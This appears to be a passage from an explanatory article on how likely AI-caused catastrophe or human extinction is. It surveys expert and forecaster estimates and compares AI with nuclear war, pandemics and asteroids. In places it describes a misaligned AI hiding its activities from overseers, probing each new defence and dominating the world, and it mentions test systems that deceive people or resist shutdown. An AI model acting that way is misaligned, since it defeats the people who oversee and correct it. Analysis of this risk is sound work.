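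Kauk put the first survey question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The typical estimate rose with the model's price, from 7.0 per cent for the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent for the most expensive. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier surveys, so they should not count as 241 more opinions.

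### How likely is a smaller catastrophe?

Forecasts about the next few years are easier to check than forecasts about 2100, but they usually concern much smaller disasters. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the specialists thought that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if present trends continued. They thought five would still exceed 10 per cent with reasonable, affordable precautions.

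Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gives the highest figures. Dangerous capabilities in the AI itself came first at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent. Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits, the risk closest to a singleton forming, came third at 18 per cent.

A "catastrophe" in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005 without endangering civilisation. The study is therefore evidence that specialists expect serious harm soon, but it provides almost no information about the risk of extinction. The researchers also warn against adding the percentages together, because one event could count under several categories.

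### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 a dispute among AI company employees brought these probabilities to a much wider audience. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives choose milder words for the press. His announcement drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

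Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

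Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports two higher estimates, one from Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Such estimates do not all measure the same thing, although newspapers often print them side by side.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
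| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | An AI-caused existential catastrophe |

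The figure from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, covers both the risk that the AI itself goes wrong and the risk that people, organisations or countries misuse it, as his full statement in Amadori and colleagues shows. Much of the figure may therefore be unrelated to a takeover or a singleton.

Hubinger's 10 per cent risk of extinction covers only ten years. The same risk in every decade would add up to 65 per cent over a century, though he has not said that it would stay constant. His figure is also hard to combine with Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. If all the extinction risk came from takeovers, Hubinger's figure would require more than a 40 per cent chance of a takeover within ten years. He may think that takeovers are deadlier than Greenblatt does, or he may be including other causes of extinction.

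Some people saw Hubinger's statement as a blunder. Others saw it as marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and saying its AI could end the world would make the product seem powerful. Marketing does not explain why Coxon resigned or why a researcher at a rival company gave a similar figure. But employees of AI companies are another self-selected group, since people who think AI will never be very powerful have less reason to spend their careers on making it safe.

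Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. An earlier list, which Amadori and colleagues reproduce, gave his own estimate as 50 per cent.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, agrees that any figure is a wild guess, but thinks an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That could still be a considerable risk, because many forecasters put the probability of a devastating nuclear war this century at several per cent. Other accounts put LeCun's figure at effectively zero. He expects developers to build AI that people can control, so his disagreement with Hubinger is mostly about alignment.

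### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good records of predicting world events, usually over months or a few years. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments for months and won prizes for persuasive reasoning. The median expert on AI gave a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

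In a later project, the institute chose people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group gave a median of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. Their figures were closer for a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would change the world.

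So far, AI has progressed faster than the sceptics expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave on average a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found no clear link between how well participants predicted the first few years and how worried they were about extinction, so the result doesn't show that the pessimists are right.

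Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a more worried group, made up largely of junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skill in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is a good sign for their timelines, but it doesn't show that they are right about what a superintelligence would do.

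### How does AI compare with other risks?

Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Participants in the tournament estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, a narrower outcome that excludes permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse.

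| Danger | Ord (existential catastrophe) | Tournament experts (extinction) | Superforecasters (extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 260 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – | – |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | – | – |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | – | – |
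| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | – | – |
| Asteroids, eruptions and similar natural disasters together | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 100 |

Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of 26, but both rank AI as the largest risk, as does Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the mean forecast on Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The order of the risks is therefore better supported than any of the numbers, although the same few arguments about AI have probably influenced all three sets of estimates.

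Nuclear war seems more likely than AI to kill hundreds of millions of people, but less likely to cause human extinction. The superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, against about 2 per cent for AI. RAND judged in its 2025 study of extinction that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he published in 2024. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the highest projections of emissions had become less plausible, and that the risk from nuclear weapons had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. Covid-19, for example, had exposed how badly governments cope with a pandemic but had also led to much faster vaccine development. He did not give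 a new table of probabilities.

RAND published a *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the US government in the same year, covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It concluded that the overall risk had been increasing and would probably increase further over the next decade, mainly because of dangers that people create or influence. It added that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse. This makes it hard to give each danger a separate row in a table, because if somebody used an AI to design a disease, the deaths could count as an AI catastrophe, an engineered pandemic or both.

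### What 200,000 years of survival can tell us

For natural disasters, we have better evidence than opinion. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant yearly chance *μ* of wiping us out, the chance of surviving *T* years would be

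(1 − *μ*)ᵀ ≈ e^(−*μT*).

A high natural risk would make our survival an extraordinary piece of luck.

| Yearly risk of natural extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Less than 1 in a million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% | 0.01% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that humanity's yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* has survived about ten times as long as our own species, and using its record lowers the second limit about tenfold. These limits include natural dangers that nobody has thought of.

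*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses Laplace's law of succession to get a looser limit of around 1 per cent a century. Under this rule, if something has never happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). With 2,000 centuries of survival, the rule gives 1 in 2,002, or 0.05 per cent.

Both methods face the objection that Tegmark and Bostrom made to an argument about particle colliders. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival may be weaker evidence than it looks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examined this bias and think it is unlikely to affect their limits. The limits are also consistent with how long other mammal and human species lasted, and we could have found the fossils of those species whether they survived or not.

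The human record sets no such limit on the risk from AI, because our ancestors survived asteroids and eruptions for 2,000 centuries but never faced a superintelligence. Even nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, which is far too short to rule out a risk of 1 per cent a year. Somebody who thinks AI is less dangerous than asteroids therefore needs an argument about AI itself.

### A different kind of danger

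Most dangers do not respond to what people do about them. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Similarly, an asteroid will not react to a spacecraft sent to deflect it. A misaligned AI, however, might look for weaknesses in each new defence and hide its activities from the people in charge, so precautions that work against an asteroid can fail against an AI. Pandemics are somewhere in between, since a virus can evolve to escape a vaccine, but not deliberately.

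Distance also gives less protection from a dominant AI than from other catastrophes. After a nuclear war, people in New Zealand might grow enough food to survive, and an isolated island might escape a pandemic by closing its ports. A dominant AI could reach survivors anywhere on Earth and stop them from rebuilding. Stored food would still help after an accident that disabled the AI.

We also know much less about how an AI catastrophe would begin. Astronomers have found and tracked nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Doctors have studied pandemics for centuries, and historians can examine false alarms that nearly started a nuclear war. Researchers can study AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown in tests, but none of these systems could have ruled the world.

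If an asteroid killed everyone, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth millions of years later. A dominant AI could prevent this by continuing to occupy the planet and use its resources. Whether this makes extinction by AI worse depends partly on what the AI is like. If it were conscious and led a good life, some people would think that part of civilisation's value had survived. If it felt nothing and made paperclips, it would have destroyed humanity's future and prevented another intelligent species from taking our place.

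AI is also unusual among existential risks because avoiding it could mean giving up large benefits, such as a cure for cancer, while deflecting an asteroid would not. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories fear that AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it, but also say it could help create a dramatically better future.

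*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how large a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on whom the planner cares about. Suppose, for example, that AI would save 10 million lives a year and that building it ten years earlier would increase the risk of extinction. The extra decade would save 100 million lives, or 1.25 per cent of a population of eight billion. If only people alive today mattered, the planner should accept up to about 1.25 percentage points of extra risk. If the planner also counted everybody who might live in the future, the acceptable risk would be far smaller. If Bostrom is right about why existential catastrophes are so bad, the second calculation is the better guide.

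### Could AI explain why we see no aliens?

The galaxy contains over a hundred billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, but astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. In the 1990s Robin Hanson suggested an explanation called the "Great Filter", a step that almost no life gets past on the way to spreading through space. In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI could be the filter, because civilisations might destroy themselves with it before they settled other planets. If AI is the filter, our own prospects are very poor.

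The trouble with this answer is that an AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space in their place. The paperclip maximiser, for instance, would use the material in other solar systems. Its factories should be at least as visible as its makers' cities would have been. We see neither, and a filter such as nuclear war or an engineered disease could explain this more easily, since it would leave nothing behind to build spacecraft.

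Some AIs would never spread beyond their home planet. One might destroy itself along with its makers, another might have a goal that needed only one planet, and an overcautious one might forbid space travel. But almost all of them would have to stay there, because even one that left could fill the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. If a million civilisations had built such AIs and 99.9 per cent of the AIs stayed, a thousand would still be expanding.

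A simpler explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that, given how little we know about the origin of life, there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The lack of any sign of aliens therefore tells us little about whether AI is dangerous. It offers little reassurance either, because we have no example of another civilisation building a superintelligence safely.

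### What would a dominant AI do to the other risks?

A well-aligned dominant AI could reduce nearly every other risk in the table by preventing wars between great powers, detecting new diseases early and deflecting asteroids. Ord's figures imply a risk of about 7 per cent a century from everything except AI. If that rate continued for a thousand years, the cumulative risk would be over 50 per cent. Accepting a one-in-ten risk to build a dominant AI could then make humanity safer in the long run, provided the AI removed the other dangers and nothing else could remove them.

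However, these figures are not a reason to hurry. At the same rate, the other risks would add up to only about 1.5 per cent over twenty years. If researchers could use that time to reduce the risk from AI from 10 to 8 per cent, waiting would still be safer. Vaccines, arms control and asteroid surveys might also reduce the other risks without a dominant AI.

AI could increase other existential risks long before any system dominates the world, for instance by helping more people make dangerous weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security experts and found urgent concern about the use of AI in nuclear systems. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of them thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership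 in AI.

Protection against one danger can also create another. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. A dominant AI that obeyed a single ruler would let that ruler do either. Dependence on the AI could also make a natural disaster worse. A huge volcanic eruption that blocked sunlight and damaged the AI's power supply might stop food deliveries everywhere at once, whereas separate countries could have relied on their own reserves.

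Even a misaligned dominant AI would prevent some disasters. It would have a reason to deflect an asteroid that threatened its factories, but not to stop a plague that killed only people.
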